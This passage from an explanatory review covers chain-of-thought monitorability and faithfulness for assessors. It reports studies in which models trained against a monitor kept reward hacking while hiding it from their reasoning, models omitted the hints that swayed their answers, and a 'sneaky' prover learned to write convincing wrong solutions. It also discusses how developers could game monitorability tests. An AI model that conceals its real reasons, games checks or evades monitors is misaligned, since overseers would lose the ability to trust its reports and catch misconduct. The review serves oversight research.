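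Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used a hint, also helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up, because monitors that saw only the new answer improved less. A hospital could ask follow-up questions only in doubtful cases to limit the extra computing.

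OpenAI examined two of its large training runs and found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, which rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI says two runs can't rule out damage from much longer training.

Xiong and colleagues found a less stable pattern in two small open models. Average monitorability scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change from that early peak ranged from −0.04 to 0.09. Training that included instruction-following exercises gave the most consistent gains, while training one model only on science made it significantly harder to monitor on coding tasks. Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, so an inspector can't infer one from the other.

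Harder test problems also lowered monitorability, the opposite of what the necessity argument might suggest. This is probably because most of the tests measured whether the text revealed the influence of a hint. A model may have to write out its calculations to solve a hard problem without having to mention the hint.

### The monitorability tax

Larger models do more computation for each token they write, which gives them more opportunity to reason without writing the reasoning down. To test the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, and tested it at several reasoning lengths.

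A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this takes a monitorability tax. The computing power needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of tokens it writes. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model uses 1.6 times as much computing power, so the tax is 60 per cent.

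The post also uses "tax" to mean a loss of capability. A developer with extra computing power could let the large model reason for longer, or switch to the smaller model and let it reason for longer still. The smaller model would be much easier to monitor but slightly less capable, and that difference in capability would be the tax.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend. The company measured capability on the kinds of problems the models had trained on. It left out waiting time, which could matter in a hospital, and the smaller model in the example has to write eight times as many tokens, one after another. The method also can't help with problems that no smaller model can solve, however long its reasoning.

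### How training can spoil the text

If a monitor can find bad intentions in a model's reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalise the model for writing them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an attempt to do this. Researchers were training a model to complete unfinished software so that it passed a set of tests. The model sometimes passed without doing the work by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. A monitor based on another model, GPT-4o, caught far more reward hacking when it could read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions.

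The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the penalty the model cheats on 30 tasks in 100 and the monitor catches 27 of them. After the penalty, it cheats on 15 and the monitor catches none. A regulator who counted warnings would see them fall from 27 to zero, even though cheating had only halved and undetected cheating had risen from 3 tasks to 15.

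The monitor in this experiment read only the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI says its example of cheating was possible only for that reason. A real monitor could also check the model's actions. But if the chain of thought no longer helps, the developer can check only the actions, which is the weaker method that monitoring the reasoning was supposed to improve on. OpenAI advises developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. If users need to see a presentable version, it suggests having a separate model write a summary.

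A framework published in 2026 predicts which rewards will do this kind of damage. It separates the reward for a model's output from any reward for its text. The developer then considers whether a text could earn the second reward while accurately describing the reasoning that earns the first. There are three possibilities:

- **No interaction.** A model that earns a reward for writing in capital letters can still describe any reasoning it likes.
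- **Agreement.** A reward for correctly calculating a patient's kidney function also tends to improve the dose.
- **Conflict.** Suppose that using the patient's ward improves the model's score for accurate doses, but mentioning the ward incurs a penalty. The model can do best on both counts by using the ward without mentioning it.

The framework's designers tested it on two tasks: inserting hidden flaws into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other kinds. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments that put pressure on the written reasoning did not reduce monitorability.

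A penalty for length can create such a conflict even though nobody wants the model to hide anything. In the coin-flip task, the penalty led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about. This is a realistic danger because shorter reasoning saves developers money. Allowing more text isn't a reliable remedy, since Xiong and colleagues found that a higher length limit during training could reduce the gains in monitorability.

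Avoiding rewards for the written reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks with rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it. After training, the models took the wrongly rewarded option 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained with correct rewards. A monitor flagged only 18 per cent of these cases. On the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

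The average monitorability score was 0.13 or 0.17, depending on the version of the metric, below the coin-tossing monitor's 0.25. The real monitor rarely flagged anything, so its few warnings could still be informative. The 2026 framework would not have predicted the low score, because there was no reward for the text to conflict with. The framework is mainly meant for tasks in which the important computation happens in the text, but a model can easily learn to write too much without reasoning about it.

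Yan and Hewitt partly repaired the damage. They used another language model to describe what the training was rewarding, based on the outputs and their rewards. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, which taught the model to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 per cent. But the repair requires a second training run, and it caused more false alarms about models trained with correct rewards.

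### What an inspector should grade

A licence for models whose reasoning looks harmless would create the same incentive as OpenAI's penalty, even if developers didn't train on the text directly. They could train ten versions of a model and submit the one that produced the fewest warnings. That version might be the safest or just the least informative. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar risk within a company. If engineers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, repeated training runs may gradually select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect.

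An inspector therefore needs test cases in which she already knows what the model did. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20 of 1,000 such cases. The monitor flags 18 of the 20 for the first model and 1 for the second, with no false alarms. A rule that favoured the model with fewer warnings would choose the second. The first model's basic monitorability score is 0.9, and the second's is 0.05.

Some easier measures need only the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same output. Those grades could give early warning that a model's text is turning into gibberish. But a fluent justification that a model made up after choosing its answer might pass both checks. Emmons and colleagues say their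 method complements tests against deliberately evasive models but can't replace them.

Developers could game a monitorability test too. A model that listed every fact in a patient's notes as a reason for the dose would never leave out a real influence. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would get a perfect score on their measure, which doesn't count false alarms. OpenAI's metric does count them, so it is harder to game this way. An inspector would also have to keep her test cases secret, or developers could train models to report their real influences only in those cases.

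Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things:

1. whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture
2. how readable the reasoning is
3. how faithful it is
4. how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
5. how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than without it

They found that each of the five has been reported by at least one of the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the three reports them all. Requiring all five would be a modest burden, but it would only change what developers publish. A legibility requirement would also need a minimum score, and nobody has established what score is high enough for a given use.

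The rule would also have to cover training. A regulator could require developers to measure monitorability at intervals and return to an earlier version of the model if it falls, which Korbak and colleagues suggest developers consider. A complete ban on rewarding or penalising the text would be easier to enforce, but it might prevent improvements in safety. Korbak and colleagues think that some training on the reasoning itself could make models behave much better, and that a small loss of monitorability might then be worth accepting. A ban limited to conflicting rewards would still allow some training of this kind. To enforce it, inspectors would need the developer's training records, because the finished model's text may look the same whether training removed the bad behaviour or only the mention of it.

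## Reasoning that reads well and reasoning that is faithful

An inspector can judge whether a chain of thought is clear and convincing by reading it, but she has to experiment on the model to find out whether it is faithful to the computation behind the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. A pharmacist will probably check a dose herself if the model's reasoning is garbled, but she has less reason to check if the reasoning is fluent, even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

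Readability is distinct from plausibility and faithfulness. The explanation "Halve the dose because it is Tuesday" is readable but implausible, and it would be faithful if the software did halve doses on Tuesdays.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness into three requirements. Suppose the dosing software writes that a patient's kidneys are weak and then recommends 2.5 mg.

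- The text is sufficient if it settles the answer, so that someone who read only the text could predict 2.5 mg.
- It is complete if it contains everything in the patient's notes that affected the answer. It is incomplete if the patient's ward also lowered the dose.
- It is necessary if the model uses it. Changing "weak" to "healthy" in the text should then change the dose.

Requiring the written reasoning to be necessary to the answer is stricter than requiring it to be faithful in the ordinary sense, because a model could choose a dose before writing anything and then describe its reasons accurately. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept this possibility in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but argue that there is no strong reason to trust reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

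Readability and faithfulness can occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A model turns a question into a short Python program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer | A model changes its answer because of a hint, then writes a justification that leaves out the hint |
| Unreadable | A printout of every calculation in a transformer with 125 million weights | A model writes a coded record of searching one maze, then gives the correct route through a different one |

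The printout is faithful because it records the computation itself. The Python program faithfully shows how the software computed the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Young (2026) adds in *Lie to Me* that the method can't handle open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

### Planting a hint

The commonest test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about. Young's version has four steps:

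1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared similar cases that differed in a feature that changed the final answer but that none of the chains of thought mentioned. That feature must therefore have influenced the answer by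 some route other than the stated reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the test on newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so greater length does not indicate faithfulness. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

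Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and were not clearly related to model size.

These figures come from a single judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Young also marked the same cases with a keyword search, then used a panel of three other language models where the search found nothing. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the answers.

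| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

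The gap for the professor hint is probably so large because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a regulator set a pass mark of 90 per cent, six of the 12 models would pass under the keyword-and-panel method and none with Claude as the judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8 per cent is also nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed between the two studies. A rule that requires a certain faithfulness score would also have to specify the hints and the judge.

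How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is also a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is mildly encouraging for someone monitoring a model for misconduct, but not for a loan applicant who wants to know every reason a bank refused her.

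It also matters whether the reader sees the chain of thought or only the final answer. A cruder keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats this divergence as a separate problem from faithfulness, since a keyword shows only that the subject came up. A pharmacist who received only the final answer would usually not see even a mention of the subject.

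The hint test counts an omission as unfaithful, even if everything the model wrote is true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this assumes a model's internal computation can be cleanly written out as a step-by-step account. If a model lowered a patient's dose because of both the patient's kidneys and the ward, an explanation that mentions only the kidneys is accurate but incomplete. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but a regulator worried about bias still needs to find the reason that was left out.

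The score also doesn't account for how often a model follows hints. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates a model's susceptibility to hints from its tendency to conceal them. Suppose one model follows 400 hints in 1,000 and acknowledges 360 of them, while another follows 10 and acknowledges one. Their faithfulness rates are 90 and 10 per cent, but the first model conceals 40 hints and the second only nine. Newer models may follow hints too rarely for their faithfulness to be measured. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in a LessWrong post on hint-based faithfulness tests, found that the model used hints much less than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the company's existing tests less informative.

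### Cutting and altering the steps

Instead of changing the question, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, did this to a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They tried four changes:

1. Cut the text after each sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
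2. Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and then ask for the answer.
3. Replace the whole text with rows of dots.
4. Have a language model that can't see the question reword the beginning, and let the original model continue.

The first two changes test whether the model uses the text. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions. When the researchers cut the text short, the model's answers to the algebra problems differed from its original answers about 44 per cent of the time, averaged over all possible cutting points, and its answers to the easiest science questions differed 2 per cent of the time.

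Putting dots in place of the written reasoning, to test whether extra computing time alone explains the benefit of writing, produced no gain in accuracy. Rewording the reasoning, to test whether the model hides information in its choice of words, made almost no difference. Both results suggest that the meaning of the text mattered, at least in a 2023 model that wrote very little.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-weight model was more likely than the 175-billion-weight model to change its answer after reasoning. They suggest using a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, which also gives up capability for legibility.

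That conclusion depends on how they measured faithfulness. A weak model that favours option A will choose it with or without reasoning, so the reasoning appears to have no effect on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied the same measure to three families of open models and initially found a similar trend with model size. Adjusting for models' preferred options lowered the weaker models' unfaithfulness scores from high to low. As the title implies, the measure may partly reflect how well a model can do the task without reasoning.

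Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more directly. For questions that Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, had answered correctly, they corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Corrupted steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
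| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had wrong numbers and the others had wrong statements, so the kind of error might have explained the difference. To rule this out, Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, and the answer was wrong 64.5 per cent of the time.

They conclude that monitoring fails on easy tasks because the text gives the monitor no useful information, and on hard tasks because the error spreads before the monitor can step in. The point about hard tasks seems too pessimistic, because the monitor only needs to step in before the hospital gives the drug, which can be after the model finishes writing.

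A model that ignores an error planted in its reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. It may have corrected the error silently, as a pharmacist might correct a wrong figure in her own notes without comment. Jia and Mu therefore say that they measured whether the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning reflects the internal computation. A small model whose training included long reasoning was much less likely to follow the corrupted steps, so a careful model could score badly on this test.

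Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid tampering with the text. They rerun the model 50 times from each point in its original reasoning and count how often it reaches the same final answer:

importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have set the problem up incorrectly. One of these sentences did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The other, which led it to a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

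Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps in a chain of thought. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, mainly on mathematics, but they suggest that a reader can understand every sentence of a chain of thought without knowing which ones produced the answer.

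### Models trained on the wrong reasoning

If reasoning helps because of its content, then training a model on irrelevant reasoning should make the model perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a route through a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving the route, each model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, in a simple code. Software could check every step, which nobody can do reliably for reasoning in ordinary English.

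One group of models trained on mazes, their correct routes, and correct records of the search for each route. A second group trained on the same mazes and routes, but with the records shuffled so that each described the search of a different maze. A third group trained on the routes alone.

| Training data | Correct routes through new mazes of the same kind | Valid search records among the correct routes |
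|---|---|---|
| Routes alone | 10.0% | None written |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled search records | 83.3% | 0% |

The gap was wider in a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes. On caves from a different generator, the model trained on shuffled records found correct routes 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for the model trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning made the models better at finding routes but did not make their records more valid. In a model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes, the share of correct routes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

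These models had about 380 million weights and never learned any human language, so they would fail the Redwood rule for readable nodes. The researchers had also trained them to write nonsense. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a commercial model's English is meaningless. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they adapted an existing language model with 8 billion weights. *Position* (2025) gives further examples from question answering, mathematics and coding, and urges researchers to stop describing such text as thinking.

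The dots in the earlier experiment didn't help, perhaps because that model had never trained on dots. Together, the results weaken the argument that written reasoning must describe how the model works out its answer because the model does better when it writes. A developer would need separate evidence that the meaning of the text causes the improvement.

### Comparing the text with the activations

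Researchers can also look inside the model while it writes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the model's activations. If the probe can predict the answer long before the text gives any sign of it, the reasoning written after that point may not have helped produce the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probe with a monitor that read the text and with the answers the models gave when forced to stop early. On general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could find the final answer far earlier than the monitor. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote.

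Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on the general-knowledge questions and 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. But some of the text did reflect the model's reasoning. Models backtracked or announced a discovery almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the expected answer.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Jia and Mu trained a probe to predict whether Gemma 2 would ignore, correct or follow a corrupted step. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found failed to switch the model from one behaviour to another in 11,556 trials. Pushing in eight directions at once switched about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error, and most of the rest stayed the same.

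Their probe also shows how easily a measurement can go wrong. It first seemed to be 99.9 per cent accurate, but some of the labels it had learned from were flawed. With better labels, its accuracy was 75 per cent.

All three kinds of test are therefore indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results, depending on the task and the model. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Without an independent way to know how a model reasons, nobody can tell how much to trust each test.

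### Mechanism or evidence

Researchers disagree about how written reasoning should be used. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using the technique made this assumption, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. On this view, the text is another output of the model, and only evidence about the model's computation can explain its answer.

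METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, defended written reasoning in a 2025 analysis. As Du and colleagues summarise it, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, which is close to the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues. A model can follow a hint that names option C without mentioning it, but if the hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation, the model probably has to write out its working. Young describes a related position, that text can be a useful guide to dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't match the computation exactly.

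*cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports this argument but points out a gap in it. A model that doesn't follow a complicated hint may be unable to decode it, or may just be less inclined to follow it when asked to reason. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is no evidence about how honestly a more capable model would write.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Explaining why a patient received 2.5 mg requires a complete and accurate account of that decision, while detecting whether a model is planning sabotage requires only a sign of the plan, even if the reasoning omits much else. An assessor should therefore demand different evidence for each use.

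If the hospital offers the text as the reason for a dose, the assessor has to show that the stated reasons changed the dose and that nothing else did. She can change the facts in the patient's notes one at a time, rerun the model after each change, and compare the effects on the dose with the stated reasons. For notes with 22 facts, this takes 22 reruns per patient, and checking every pair of facts takes another 231. She should also repeat each run, because a model can give different answers to the same notes by chance.

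If a developer claims that the reasoning text will give warning of dangerous plans, the assessor has to show that the model can't carry out such a plan without writing, and also rule out a private code, since the maze models needed their text but wrote nothing true in it. Having another model reword the reasoning is a reasonable check, because performance should hold up if it depends on the ordinary meaning of the words. She would still need test cases with known behaviour, as she would for a monitorability score.

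How far a reviewer can trust a model's written reasoning also depends on its content. If the model writes that it is using a stolen answer key, she has good reason to investigate, even if the model usually leaves such things out. If it writes nothing suspicious, she can be only as confident as tests of its faithfulness justify. Text she can't read gives her no such reassurance, even if it is faithful. The developer would have to translate it and show that the translation predicts what the model does.

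## Training models to be easy to check

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can judge correctly, in the hope that people will find them easier to judge too. Researchers have mostly tried this on school mathematics, where software can check the final answers.

Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes the solutions the prover and the weaker model that scores them the verifier. A prover's work is checkable if it meets two conditions. Completeness means the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind, including solutions designed to fool it. Together, the conditions rule out a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything.

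Real networks can meet these conditions only approximately. The researchers prove that an idealised contest between the two models reaches a stable outcome if and only if both conditions hold, but the proof assumes a prover that can write any possible solution.

### The prover-verifier game

OpenAI's experiment used two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in initial training. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to a standard set of grade-school problems, then gave half of the total to each model. Training went in rounds:

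1. Train a fresh copy of the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems. Some come from the original prover and the rest from the provers of earlier rounds, so a trick that fooled one verifier becomes an example for the next.
2. Train a fresh copy of the prover. For each problem, a prompt tells it to be either "helpful", which means giving a right solution, or "sneaky", which means giving a wrong one that looks right.
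3. End the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions. If it gives a right solution the score a and a wrong one the score b, its implied confidence that the right one is better is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88 per cent. Training changes the weights to bring it closer to 100.

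The prover's reward depends on its role, whether the answer is right, and how far the verifier's score is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

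The prover loses one point for any solution with a below-average score. In this batch, the helpful prover therefore loses more for the right solution in the third row than for the wrong one in the second. This can't happen in the idealised contest, and it may explain some of the method's loss of accuracy. But Kirchner and colleagues got worse results from a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

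OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover changed between rounds 1 and 3. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is all correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the solution against the question.

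The verifiers also improved. The researchers tested them by training new provers solely to fool them. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, these provers never succeeded after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until round 4.

The gap between the two models has to be the right size. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, training became unstable, and one solution gave a man's age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Even so, a regulator who accepted checkability training as evidence would have to ask which verifier the developer used.

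### What the judges could check

Legibility to a small model is useful only if it carries over to people. Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were right, allowing 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They balanced right and wrong solutions, discarded the work of four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the prover only to get answers right. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Over successive rounds of checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately.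 By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's.

By Kim and Lee's figures, the legibility tax in this experiment was 20 percentage points, because OpenAI's method reached 60 per cent accuracy and training for correctness alone reached 80 per cent. OpenAI says its method achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which implies that the original model scored about 40 per cent.

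| Model | Right answers | Errors by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 40% (implied) | Fewest, roughly |
| Trained only for correctness | 80% | Nearly twice as many |
| Trained to be checkable | 60% | About as many as for the original |

What the tax buys is roughly a halving of the judges' errors. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what happens after the check. Suppose people use only the solutions that a judge accepts, and that judges are wrong about 30 per cent of the solutions from the model trained for correctness and 15 per cent of those from the checkable model. (These error rates are invented, but keep the ratio of about two to one.) If the rates are the same for right and wrong solutions, 1,000 problems turn out like this:

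| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 560 | 510 |
| Right solutions rejected | 240 | 90 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 140 | 340 |

The same number of wrong solutions gets through with either model, because the checkable model makes twice as many mistakes but the judges miss half as large a share of them. The model trained for correctness also supplies 50 more right solutions. The checkable model's only advantage is that a larger share of its rejected solutions are wrong (79 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the other model), so staff who rework rejected solutions would waste less time.

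On these figures, checkability training gives no extra protection against honest mistakes. The case for it is stronger if a model might try to mislead its users, because its past accuracy is a poor guide and people have to rely on the check. But the evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weak. In a pilot study with ten judges, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted the result.

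In the pilot, the helpful and sneaky provers are a single network with two different prompts. A developer who sold the helpful prover would therefore be selling a model that had also been trained to write mistakes that readers miss. The developer would need to include evidence in the assurance case that nothing in ordinary use brings out the sneaky behaviour, or train the two roles in separate networks.

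Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the legibility tax. They could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they know of no principled way to choose when. They also trained the model to make legible the chain of thought it needed to work out the answer. A separate model could have rewritten that reasoning for readers afterwards.

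### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tested this idea. They first trained a model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, read the problem and the solver's working and wrote a new solution for the verifier. The game was now between the verifier and two kinds of translator. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. A sneaky translator, which saw the correct answer so it could avoid giving it, had to make a wrong answer convincing.

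The solver got 57.0 per cent of 1,024 test problems right. After translation, it was 56.9 per cent, about one problem fewer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee also trained a single model with their own version of OpenAI's game, and it scored 22.3 per cent.

That last comparison exaggerates the benefit of translation. Kim and Lee changed several details of OpenAI's method and stopped the game at round 4. Their single model also had to write its proof without working through the problem privately first, which they acknowledge might be another main cause of its low score. The result for the translator is more persuasive, but copying an answer was unlikely to reduce accuracy much.

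Translation takes extra computing power. Kim and Lee's solver and translator are both versions of a model with 7 billion weights. If the solver writes 400 tokens and the translator 200, translation adds a legibility tax of at least 50 per cent in computing power, even though accuracy has barely changed. For many uses this would be a good trade, since a developer can buy more computing power but can't always make a model more accurate.

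Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, so the benefit of the trade is less clear. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation appears to work out that today's figure is 126 and then go straight to the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has essentially the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Anyone who can do the sum will spot the difference, but the text provides little help.

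### A proof of the answer or an account of the reasoning

"Faithful" has a narrow meaning in this work. The translator is prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answers match and how convincing the verifier finds the text. If the solver reached 168 by a lucky guess, the translator would still receive a full reward for a convincing derivation. The result is evidence that the answer is right, but not of how the solver found it, which a faithful chain of thought would show.

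The reward also has a flaw when the solver is wrong. The training compares four translations at a time. A translation that is less convincing than average loses 2 points, while one that is more convincing than average loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, up to a maximum of about 1.7 with four translations. The translator therefore does best by making the wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. The verifier is learning to reject such answers at the same time, but a human reader hasn't had that training.

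In mathematics, a reader may not care how the solver found a proof, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless, and ordinary software can check one written in a formal language. Medical recommendations seldom have that kind of proof. Suppose the hospital's solver lowers a dose because the patient is on the kidney ward, but the translator writes that the patient's kidneys work poorly. If the patient is on that ward and does have poor kidney function, the pharmacist will approve the dose without learning that it depended on the ward.

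An inspector could test whether the translator is translating the working by giving it two sets of working that reach the same dose for different reasons. If both translations cite the kidneys, the translator is writing a justification from the notes and the answer. The system might still be useful, but it would not meet a legibility requirement.

Separating solving from translation also avoids rewarding the solver's chain of thought for looking good, which is partly why Kirchner and colleagues recommend translation. A monitor could then read the solver's working while the pharmacist reads the translation. But OpenAI's model trained only for correctness wrote solutions that people could barely follow, so a monitor may find the solver's working hard to follow too.

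### Rewarding each step

Two earlier experiments suggest that supervising a model's reasoning need not reduce accuracy. Outcome supervision trains a model, or the reward model that scores its work, only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on a score for each step.

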